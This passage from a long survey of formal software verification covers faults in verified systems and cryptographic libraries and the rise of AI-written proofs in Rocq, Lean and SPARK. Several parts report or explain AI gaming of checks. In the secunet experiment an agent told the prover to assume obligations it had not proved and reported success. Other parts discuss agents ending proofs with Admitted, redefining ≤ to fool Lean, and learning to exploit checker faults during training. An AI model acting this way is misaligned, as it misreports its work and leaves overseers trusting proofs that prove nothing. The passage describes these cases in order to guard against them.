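For comparison, they sampled 555 faults that users and developers had reported in four unproved systems over one year. Twelve were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. This supports the value of the proofs, but protocol faults made up only about 2% of the sample. Most of the rest were in storage and management tools, many of which the three research prototypes didn't have.

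### Thirteen faults in cryptographic libraries

Bhargavan now works at Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Only parts of libcrux have proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and attributes nine of them to unverified code. One of the nine mixed up the order of bytes on some machines and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

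Another fault involved the message counter in hpke-rs. The library encrypts each message with a number that must never repeat under the same key. It kept count in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter would return to zero and the numbers would repeat. Few users would send that many messages under one key, but the library should have stopped encrypting before the numbers repeated.

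A third fault disabled a security check on signatures made with ML-DSA, one of the two algorithms in Apple's proofs. For the smallest version of the algorithm, the program should reject a signature if any number in it reaches 130,994, according to *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software. The program used a limit of 262,066 instead, because part of its formula was doubled. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything.

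Kobeissi places the other four faults in "formally verified specification and proof code". One concerns ML-KEM, the other algorithm Apple proved, which stores some numbers in rounded form. To restore a 4-bit number, the program multiplies it by 3,329, adds 8, divides by 16 and drops the fraction. Adding 8, half the divisor, rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. It therefore turned 0 into 104, while the running code correctly returned 0.

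An attempt to prove the code against this specification should have failed, since the two disagree on every rounded input. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains that the build settings made the tools accept the relevant proof obligations unchecked. For the same reason, the tools did not catch a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM encryption or a false lemma that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped the lemma's module because checking it was slow, although the project's status page listed the module as fully verified.

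The last fault was a definition of multiplication, used in the ML-DSA proofs, that returned x times x instead of x times y. Kobeissi argues that this makes the proofs that depend on it worthless. That seems too strong, because the solver had no access to the definition and relied instead on separate, unproved statements about ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does. But the definition contradicts those statements, so the solver could prove anything if someone later let it use both.

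On 12 February 2026 Bhargavan responded to the first reports, writing that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He wrote that the known bugs were in unverified parts, and that one was his own mistake in a code path that his test machines never ran. Symbolic Software replied by publishing its three ML-KEM examples. None of the three was an error in the running code, so they don't refute his statement. But if nobody had checked the proofs, that code wasn't verified. Bhargavan also wrote that the company reruns its proofs before accepting any change, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no setting that would have run the slow proofs.

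Kobeissi's firm does security work for clients and was by then in an open quarrel with Cryspen over the disclosure of the faults, so his harsher judgments are best read with some caution. But readers can check his main findings against the published code, and Cryspen corrected both faults in the ML-DSA signature check in March 2026. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) records further corrections.

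### Wi-Fi keys and processor caches

The Wi-Fi attack of 2017 also relied on message numbers repeating under the same key. In a simplified cipher that adds a secret digit to each digit of a message and drops the tens, the secret digit 6 turns the messages 3 and 8 into 9 and 4. An eavesdropper who knows that the first message was 3 can subtract it from 9 to recover the 6, then decrypt the second message. Real ciphers derive their secret digits from the key and a message number, so repeating the number under the same key produces the same digits again.

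When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two sides agree on a key in an exchange called a handshake. In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key again, which reset its message numbers. The key stayed secret and the participants were genuine, so the proof still held. Nobody had stated that a device must not reinstall a key already in use. The Stanford proof was done by hand, but checking it by machine would not have exposed this omission.

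Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) describes a similar omission in Bertie, a program for secure web connections. Researchers had formally studied Bertie's handshake, but the program never checked that a server's certificate belonged to the site the user wanted, so an impostor could present its own certificate. Bhargavan notes that the projects his company maintains differ in how ready they are for real use.

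In other cases someone does state an assumption, or builds it into the model, and it turns out to be false. Consider this line, where the array a has ten elements:

```
if i < 10 then r := a[i]
```

A modern processor often guesses the result of the test and carries on before it knows the answer. If the guess is wrong, it cancels the change to r, but the cancelled read can leave a trace in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program may be able to detect the trace by timing its own memory reads. The Spectre attack, published in January 2018, exploits this. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) use almost the same line of code in *BP*, a paper on the fine print and side effects of proofs. They point out that one could build a model of the cache that leaves out the processor's guessing, and prove that the line affects only the parts of the cache its own variables can occupy. The proof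 would be valid for that model, but the claim would be false on many real processors.

seL4's confidentiality theorem left out time and caches, so Spectre didn't contradict it. A smaller leak came closer. When Murray and his colleagues finished that proof in 2012, they warned in their paper that a careless move to a new processor with extra registers could open a leak the proof would miss. Within a month Anna Lyons found one on the very processor they had used. The chip records whether a program has reserved a memory location for an update, and the kernel didn't clear this record when it switched programs, so one program could conceivably signal to another. The model of the hardware omitted the record because the kernel never used it. The team then used a more complete model of the processor to look for anything else the kernel had to clear.

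### What users get from a proof

Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof's main benefit is that it shows reviewers where to look. Reviewers of seL4 can largely set aside thousands of lines of C and concentrate on the proof's assumptions. Writing a proof also forces people to examine a system closely, and they may find faults long before the proof is finished.

Few customers can do this kind of review. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 along with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains on its website why the proofs don't guarantee this. A supplier can benefit from this misunderstanding, and a buyer may choose a verified product mainly to avoid blame if something goes wrong.

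People also change software so that they can prove things about it. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires most interrupts to be turned off. Someone who uses seL4 only to keep programs out of each other's memory may not need this, but nobody had proved a version of the theorem for that simpler case. The scheduler that the seL4 team introduced for the same proof may leak information through timing. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to the WireGuard protocol so that they could analyse it with standard methods. Their proof covers the modified protocol and doesn't show whether the extra message stops any real attack.

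Murray and van Oorschot ask how many of the changes developers make for a proof also stop attacks. They have no figures and don't claim that such changes are often harmful. seL4's developers found many real faults while proving it correct, so at least some of their changes were worthwhile.

### Where the faults came from

The two studies by outsiders found 29 faults:

| Origin | Distributed systems | libcrux and hpke-rs |
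|---|---|---|
| Unproved code, or the software beneath the program | 11 | 9 |
| Specification or definition | 2 | 3 |
| Proof tools, or a proof nobody checked | 3 | 1 |

Missing properties and false assumptions are harder to count, partly because they overlap with these categories. Chapar's developers answered three of the reports by saying that their theorem holds if the network behaves as assumed. Chapar used a network service that can lose or repeat messages, so either the assumption or the code that failed to make it true could be at fault. Faults may also come from translating code into a form suitable for proof. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the tool that does this for libcrux's Rust code and identifies ways in which the two versions can differ.

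Faults with different origins need different checks. Fonseca and colleagues tested the interface code, gave the proof tools false statements to see whether the tools would reject them, and disabled parts of the program to see whether the proof still passed. These checks detect 13 of the 16 faults. They would not have found the Wi-Fi fault, because someone first had to think of the property to check.

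The large share of faults at the edges in the table is consistent both with the view that proof works wherever people apply it and with the view that it merely pushes faults to the edges. Proof can raise that share without adding any faults there. Suppose a program has 60 faults in its core and 40 in the code around it. If a proof removes 57 of those in the core, 43 remain, and 93% of them are at the edges.

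The evidence that proof removes faults is fairly good. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors, and the Csmith study found no wrong code from CompCert's proved passes except where the description of the processor was incomplete. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple's proof work exposed the error in ML-DSA before the company deployed the code. There is less evidence that proof adds faults elsewhere, though it can if developers test the surrounding code less because they trust the core, or if the proof requires extra wrappers and translators. libcrux had many such wrappers, but ordinary libraries have them too.

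### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies shows how many faults a similar program would have had without a proof. Fonseca and colleagues declined to compare their 16 faults with the 555 in unproved systems, because the unproved systems were much larger, had far more users and had been searched for faults in a different way. In a message to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the useful question is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources.

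Simple fault counts can mislead when comparing cryptographic libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's maintainers fixed 12 vulnerabilities in January 2026, some in code dating back to 1998. One was a memory error that might have let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. HACL\*'s proofs rule out this kind of error. Kobeissi's count of thirteen is similar, but OpenSSL has a far wider range of functions and has had decades of review, while libcrux was still in pre-release. Four of the thirteen also had no effect on the running code.

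A fair test of verification would give two equally skilled teams the same requirements and budget, have only one team write proofs, and then have outsiders spend equal time searching each program for faults. Tokeneer came closest to this, but its proved and unproved parts had different functions.

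## Proofs written by AI, 2019 to 2026

People wrote the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, and their time made up most of its cost. By late 2026, large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, were writing proofs many times as long. LLMs had started with much smaller tasks.

### One step at a time

In a proof assistant, a person proves a theorem by typing commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. From 2019, researchers trained models on human-written proofs to predict the next tactic from the current goal. A search program tried the most likely tactics and backtracked when it got stuck.

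Long proofs were difficult for such systems. If a model picks the right tactic 90% of the time and can't go back, it completes a 20-step proof only about 12% of the time. Going back helps, but the number of paths to try grows quickly with the length of the proof.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, collected the results of earlier systems for Rocq, including these:

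| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | 13,137 | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501, from CompCert | 19.4% |
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 | 40.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118, from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 | 32.0% |

The percentages don't form a single trend, because the theorems differed and the first two figures exclude help from automatic solvers. Nearly all the theorems concerned programs that do one thing at a time, which are easier to prove correct.

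Emily First and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst instead asked the model for a whole proof. Their system, Baldur, wrote a proof in Isabelle and, if Isabelle rejected it, tried again using the error message. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) reports that Baldur and an older tool, Thor, together proved nearly 66% of the test theorems.

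The seL4 proofs were harder for these methods. In one test GPT-4 proved only 20% of a set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of them have one-line proofs. Results improved when researchers trained small models specifically on seL4. In February 2026 one such model, which can run on an organisation's own computers, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the parts of the project that its developers consider important.

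In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) reached up to 77.6%. They kept the step-by-step search but added conventional tools. One repairs tactics that Isabelle has rejected. Others look for counterexamples, which show that a goal is false and so can't be proved. If a bad step in the division proof left the goal r ≥ y for all r and y, for example, the values r = 2 and y = 5 would refute it, and the search could abandon that path. When the search gets stuck, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool tries to finish the proof with automatic solvers.

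The two seL4 results come from different sets of theorems, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. He and colleagues used a benchmark on which an earlier project had proved 88 of 1,077 theorems. A percentage of theorems also gives a one-line lemma the same weight as a very long one, and the theorems left over may be the ones that take the most work. He and colleagues measured effort more directly by having experts work with the system, and report that the experts' proof-writing fell by 79.8% on average.

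### The agent and the checker

A coding agent is an LLM that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. Companies sell such agents for ordinary programming. Kan and colleagues gave one of them, Claude Code, the task of writing Rocq proofs without telling it how. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. Their system, Aria, surrounds the agent with a simple loop:

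```
repeat up to 30 times for each lemma:
    the agent reads the project's files and writes a whole proof
    reject the proof if it leaves a gap, changes the lemma
        or assumes what it should prove
    Rocq checks the proof
    if Rocq accepts it, go to the next lemma
    otherwise return the failing step, the error message
        and the goal that remained
```

The second step is necessary because Rocq lets a user end an unfinished proof with the command `Admitted`. Other proofs can then rely on the lemma as if it were proved. This helps a person working on a long proof, but an agent could use it to get a file without errors while leaving proofs unfinished. Aria also stops the agent from adding axioms, dropping lemmas or importing further libraries.

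A wrong proof costs time and computing but does no harm, because Rocq rejects it. This makes proof an unusually good use for LLMs, which often give wrong answers confidently. (Faults in checkers are another matter, as IronFleet's build program showed.)

Kan and colleagues tested Aria mainly on Iris, a library for proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Iris is based on separation logic, in which a statement about a piece of code mentions only the memory that the code uses, and the rest of memory stays unchanged. The seL4 group had spent much of its effort showing that one part of the kernel doesn't overwrite another part's pointers, and separation logic shortens such arguments. Even so, an expert can spend hours or days proving a single Iris lemma.

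The LLM system Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris. It also proved all 217 lemmas used in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library about formal languages. Earlier LLM systems had proved about one in eight of those 318. No expert helped with any of Aria's proofs.

The feedback alone doesn't explain this result. Baldur had also used error messages, and so had He and colleagues when they asked two strong general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to prove an seL4 theorem that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps. One model cited a nonexistent lemma, `hoare_seq_ext`, and several rounds of corrections didn't produce a valid proof.

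An agent in that position can search the project for the lemma's real name, which a model answering a single prompt can't do. But Aria also used a newer model. Kan and colleagues argue that the agent does better because it chooses its own strategy, and their results show that a fixed strategy is unnecessary. The older systems in their table ran on weaker models, so comparing scores can't show how much of the improvement came from letting the agent choose and how much from the model.

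### Had the models seen the proofs?

Iris came out in 2015 and its proofs are public, so Claude's training data probably included many of them, or similar ones. Kan and colleagues also tried Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, where nobody had yet translated the proofs, and it proved all of them. This makes direct copying less likely, though the model may still have learned the Rocq proofs in training and translated them.

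Exposure to the proofs isn't enough to explain the perfect score on Iris either. The seL4 proofs are also public, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on the three-step proof with web search switched off. But a better model may also memorize more of its training data, so the Iris score probably reflects both skill and memorization, in unknown proportions.

A finished library would also be an easier test than a new project even if the model had never seen it. Somebody had already divided Iris into 4,257 statements, each provable from earlier ones. An agent given those statements doesn't have to come up with the lemmas, whereas the seL4 group had to find its invariants as well as prove them.

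An expert at Galois, the firm that makes SAW and Cryptol, described this division of labour in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Claude Code completed many complex steps alone, but the expert had to act as "project manager" for the whole formalization. In July 2025 the blockchain developer Category Labs spent four person-weeks writing a Rocq proof by hand that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company guesses that agents could now do more than 95% of that proof.

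Better evidence comes from software that nobody had proved correct before, because a model can't remember a proof that doesn't exist.

### A Unix kernel in 102 days

Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT chose xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Its authors had not designed it for proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how Claude Code wrote most of the proof, based on Iris, while they planned it. The following table compares the result with the original seL4 proof:

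| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Human effort on the proof | about 20 person-years | two authors, 102 days |
| Processors running at once | one | eight |
| Compiler | assumed correct | no longer assumed |
| Start-up code and assembly | assumed correct | proved |
| Every call to the kernel returns | proved | not proved |

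The proof doesn't depend on the compiler because its theorem is about the finished file of machine instructions. It starts from a formal description of the RISC-V processor, a design that any manufacturer may use, and covers each stage of carrying out an instruction. Writing such a proof by hand would be extremely tedious, since it has about 240 lines per line of source code, ten times the ratio for seL4. Despite this length, Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the whole development from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean.

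The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. This must hold even when several processors run at once, and files must survive a power failure during a write. The theorem covers several other commands in the same way. An unproved program may print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel.

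One weakness of the specification is that it limits which outputs the system may produce without requiring any, so a kernel that prints nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this, and they ran the system to show that it prints the expected text. They also didn't prove that one program can't learn another's secrets, a proof that took the seL4 group over three person-years.

The work exposed 11 faults in xv6, some of which could crash it, as well as one in the official description of the RISC-V processor and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean. The last two show that the trusted base can contain mistakes too. The proof still required a lot of human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed its layers and many of its intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

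### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find inputs that crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short routine that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as an image to decode.

A fuzz test can also be read as an incomplete specification, since its author evidently wants no input to crash the library. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, to prove this for every input up to a certain size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the results on 22 October. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs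 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Fuzzing had missed several faults that the proof work uncovered. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden faults in software"), drawing on another outlet's report, speaks of hundreds and lists five:

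- a counter that can fall below zero during decompression and lead to a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of file operations
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files
- a logical error that lets someone bypass a restriction on loading files

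As an example of the first kind of fault, suppose a decompressor has room for 3 more bytes and the next instruction in the file is to write 4. If the program subtracts 4 from 3 in a 32-bit variable that can't hold negative numbers, the result wraps round to 4,294,967,295. The program then behaves as if it had four billion bytes of room, and the following writes damage other data. Random inputs may never reach this state, but a proof has to show that the program never subtracts more than the room left, so the attempt fails at the faulty line. Claude also corrected faults it had found and proved the corrected programs.

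Astrée had proved a similar property of Airbus's flight software, but its developers had tailored it to that kind of program. Anthropic and Theorem dealt with 123 libraries by many authors, a considerably wider range of code.

These theorems still fall far short of functional correctness. An image decoder could return a blank picture for every file and never crash. A no-crash proof might also fail to rule out the last fault in the list, unless the fuzz test contains an assertion about it. The libraries average about two proved entry points each, and the theorem may not cover a program that calls other functions, or the same ones in another order.

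The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs, compiled for RISC-V with all their libraries included and running in a model of Linux. Most phones and personal computers use other processors, so they run different machine code from the code Claude proved. Correcting a fault in the source helps everyone, but the guarantee holds only for the RISC-V code. Anthropic acknowledges that the software may still have faults and that the proofs hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

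### Signal's encryption library

On 10 November Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory, presented a system called AlphaProof Code. It had used the system on a version of libsignal compiled for ARM processors and Linux. Libsignal is the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The theorems are about security, which is harder to prove than the absence of crashes.

Signal calculates each new message key from earlier secrets in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who steals a key today can't work out yesterday's. The two devices also regularly mix in new secrets, which stops a thief who no longer has access to the device from working out later keys. According to DeepMind's theorems, the code provides these protections, keeps messages confidential and confirms who sent them. The theorems cover both the exchange that opens a conversation and later key changes.

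People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every one. Agents using a version of Google's Gemini 4 model then wrote the proofs in Lean. About 1.2 million lines concern the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Other agents audited the work and selected about 1% for people to examine.

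DeepMind found no new faults in the parts it checked. To test whether faults could be detected using the specifications, the researchers put two old, corrected bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure. That is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents hadn't found the right argument. However, two known bugs are a small sample.

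The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. They make up only 0.4% of the total but are about three times as long as seL4's C code. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations meet their specifications. HACL\* and Fiat-Crypto were built to prove such operations, but DeepMind's theorems don't rule out a fault in the ones libsignal uses. The proof covers one compiled version of one library, not the rest of the Signal app. It doesn't cover WhatsApp either, although some headlines extended the result to it because it uses the same protocol.

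DeepMind says the work took four weeks and would have taken experts years. Tom's Hardware compares this with "twenty years" for seL4, but that figure is in person-years, spread over a team. A fair comparison would need the number of people who worked on the project at DeepMind and the price of the computing, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind didn't disclose the cost. The researchers also had help from Signal's earlier proofs about parts of the code.

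DeepMind's researchers call this the first formal verification, by any method, of an implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this". The claim needs that qualifier because other groups had already verified parts of the software for secure web connections. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, called the translation of running code into Lean theorems a major breakthrough, and said earlier proofs had covered smaller portions of the code. He knows the library well, but his company benefits from the result.

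Almost everything known about these projects comes from the people who carried them out. Zeldovich, who worked on xv6, also co-wrote Anthropic's article, so the two aren't fully independent. Proofs are easier to verify than most claims by AI companies because outsiders who have the files can run the checker, though somebody still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published their files, and DeepMind is publishing its specification and proof.

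### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, before any of these results, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He expected agents to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years, which would make proof affordable for much more software. He also expected AI to produce so much code that people would want proofs instead of human review. The main difficulty would then be writing the specification, which he thought far easier than writing a proof.

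For lemmas that somebody has already stated, Aria reached the automation he predicted in about seven months. Experts still choose the properties and plan the proof for whole systems, as they did for xv6 and Signal. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that several startups are building AI systems that could verify in hours or days what takes experts years. He adds that software is messier than mathematics, because someone must first decide how each program should behave.

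If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on xv6 on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.03 person-days per line of code. seL4 took half a person-day per line, roughly sixteen times as much, even though its theorem covers less of the machine. At the xv6 rate, seL4's cost of $330 a line would fall to about $20, not counting the agents' computing. That is still far more than the $2.50 a line that the invoicing company described earlier could justify.

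A second project could reuse the model of the processor and much of the groundwork, and Anthropic expects reuse and better models to make proofs of critical components much cheaper. No-crash proofs also require less specification work, since the fuzz tests already exist. They could therefore become routine well before proofs of functional correctness, which would still require someone at the invoicing company to write down what a correct invoice is.

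## Specifications and proof checkers when AI writes the proofs

When an agent writes the proof, people still have to decide whether the theorem expresses the property they want and whether to trust the proof checker that accepted the proof. Agents often write the specification as well, and a bad specification can pass the checker as easily as a good one.

### Bad specifications that pass

A specification may be too weak. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leaves the rest alone. Given [5, 9, 4, 2], it should return [2, 9, 4, 5]. The paper's specification requires that the output contain the same numbers as the input, that every third element be in order, and that the other elements stay where they were. If an AI omits the first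 condition, [0, 9, 4, 0] also satisfies the specification.

One way to find such gaps is to mutate a correct program, for example by replacing a < with a >, and check whether the specification rejects the wrong outputs. A mutant that sorts in the wrong direction returns [5, 9, 4, 2], which even the weak specification rejects. Another mutant copies the smaller number into both places and returns [2, 9, 4, 2]. The weak specification accepts this output, which exposes the missing condition. The method therefore finds a gap only if somebody tries the right kind of mutation.

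Mutation doesn't help when the specification restates the code. Suppose a contract promises 10% off orders of $100 or more, but the programmer wrote `total > 100`. An AI that derives the specification from the code writes this:

```
if total > 100 then price = 0.9 × total, else price = total
```

The proof succeeds, and the specification rejects every mutant that charges a different price, including the mutant that corrects the fault. A test taken from the contract exposes the problem, because the contract price for an order of exactly $100 is $90.

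A specification can also assume what it should prove. The two-line division program, which always answers 0 with remainder x, meets the full specification only when x < y. If an agent adds that condition to the precondition, the program passes. The theorem is true, since 3 divided by 5 does give 0 with remainder 3, but it no longer covers inputs where x ≥ y, for which the quotient is not 0. Checking a few ordinary inputs against the precondition shows that it excludes them. An agent can also use a command such as Rocq's `Admitted` to have a claim accepted without proof. A text search finds such commands, but a person has to judge whether each one is justified.

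### How well models write specifications

Yang and his colleagues asked six models to write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming tasks. Each task had about 756 correct examples on average, plus 10 wrong ones made by mutation. A specification counted as good if a model could prove that it accepted all the correct examples and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, writing good specifications for 28.05% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 1.22%.

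These scores probably understate how well the models wrote specifications. Experts had also written a specification for each task, which took several person-weeks, and the researchers used these to compare the models as provers. Gemini did best, but it could complete the proofs for the correct examples in only 50 of the 164 tasks (30.49%). Even perfect specifications might therefore have scored little more than 30%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at proofs.

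*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic, and it needs many annotations besides the precondition and postcondition. For example, the programmer has to say when to "open" the statement "a list starts here", which replaces it with its definition, and when to "close" it again. A function that adds an item to the end of a list needs 34 lines of annotation for 16 lines of code.

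Only 31.4% of the outputs verified. The researchers repaired a sample of 50 failed functions by hand and traced 94% of the errors to gaps in knowledge specific to tools like VeriFast, such as their syntax and rules about memory. Few errors came from faulty general reasoning. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also from 2025, so a current agent would probably do better.

Wrong annotations of this kind waste time, but the verifier rejects them. A specification that changes what the program is supposed to do is more dangerous, because the verifier may accept a proof of it. Fan and colleagues found that the models preserved the intended behaviour in about 92% of preconditions and postconditions. A person would have to catch the remaining 8% or so.

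### 77,700 lines from coding agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at the German security company secunet. Coding agents, running first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of Ada and SPARK programs, which includes cryptography, secure network connections and a messaging client. SPARK's proof tool proved all 49,280 obligations. A human supervisor chose between alternatives and reviewed the results but wrote no proofs.

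For most of the collection, including all the network protocols, the main result is that the programs have no run-time errors. Simpler parts, such as AES encryption, have been proved functionally correct.

Philipp estimates that the agents cut the human time required by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one program, FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a similar program and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a factor of 40 less. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it does not cover proofs of functional correctness, which usually take much more work.

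One of the faults that the proofs did not detect was in FrodoKEM. The program always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. This causes no run-time error, but published test examples for the larger versions exposed it.

Another fault was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each key from a list of values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, but when the program was run with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the two sides appeared to connect and then the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated without error. An agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in each, so the tests' expected results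 have to come from an independent source.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early program, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice in the agent's instructions. The agent then marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't forbid that altogether, because code that deals with the network needs the exemption.

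### When the model has to guess the rule

In December 2026 Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which describes a test that separates knowing a rule from checking it. Logic bugs are faults in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, usually without crashing, such as an image decoder swapping red and blue.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover 21 known faults in four open-source projects, nine of them in the database SQLite. A fault counted as found if the model supplied an input for which the faulty and corrected programs gave different results. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found 8 faults when it had to guess the invariant from the code, and all 21 when the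 researchers stated it. Ordinary code review by an agent found 11 without the stated invariant and 20 with it.

So for these faults, the model could nearly always check the code once it knew the rule, and working out the rule was harder. However, the researchers chose each rule because they knew the program violated it, so giving the model the rule also showed it where to look. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, nearly all of which the program obeys, so it would narrow the search much less.

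Models are also getting better at finding faults without being told the invariant. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 faults, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains some of this, because recent models recognised at least eight of the ten faults disclosed by the end of 2024 without seeing the code. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine faults that no model recognised.

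A model can guess a rule only if the material it is given reveals it. If the discount code checks `total > 100` and the model hasn't seen the contract, it can't tell from the code that a customer who spends exactly $100 should pay $90.

### Fooling the checker

The same project found new faults, including more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether a program is safe to run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. In one case, the compiler accepted supposedly safe code that used memory after releasing it. A proof checker does a similar job and can have similar faults.

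Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq limit this danger with a small kernel that checks every finished proof, however it was produced. But the kernel checks the proof only against the final logical statement, and the rest of the file can mislead a reader about what that statement means. Because Lean users can define their own notation, an agent could redefine ≤ so that it is always true and then prove that the list [3, 1, 2] is in order. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true under that definition. Lean also runs code from a file while compiling it, so a malicious file can interfere with more than its own proof.

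Faults in the logic are more serious, since a single accepted contradiction makes every statement provable. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, have labelled more than 80 reports as faults of this kind. Mathematicians and engineers could tolerate occasional faults because they wanted real proofs and would have been suspicious of an absurd theorem.

AI systems often learn to write proofs by trial and error, as Metz explains, with a proof checker determining whether each attempt worked. Suppose one attempt in ten million triggers a fault that makes the checker accept a false theorem. A person who submits 10,000 proofs in a career has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A training run of 100 million attempts would trigger it about ten times, and each time the model would get the same reward as for a valid proof. It could then learn to exploit the fault.

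Having a second, independently written program check the same proof makes this harder, because a false proof has to get past both checkers. SPARK's tool can use several solvers, but it accepts an obligation as soon as one of them proves it, so adding a solver adds another program to the trusted base. Lean's developers also describe Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It takes the theorem from a separate trusted file and checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, using only permitted axioms. This guards against the altered ≤ sign, but it can't tell whether the trusted file contains the right theorem.

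### Reading the statement and reading the code

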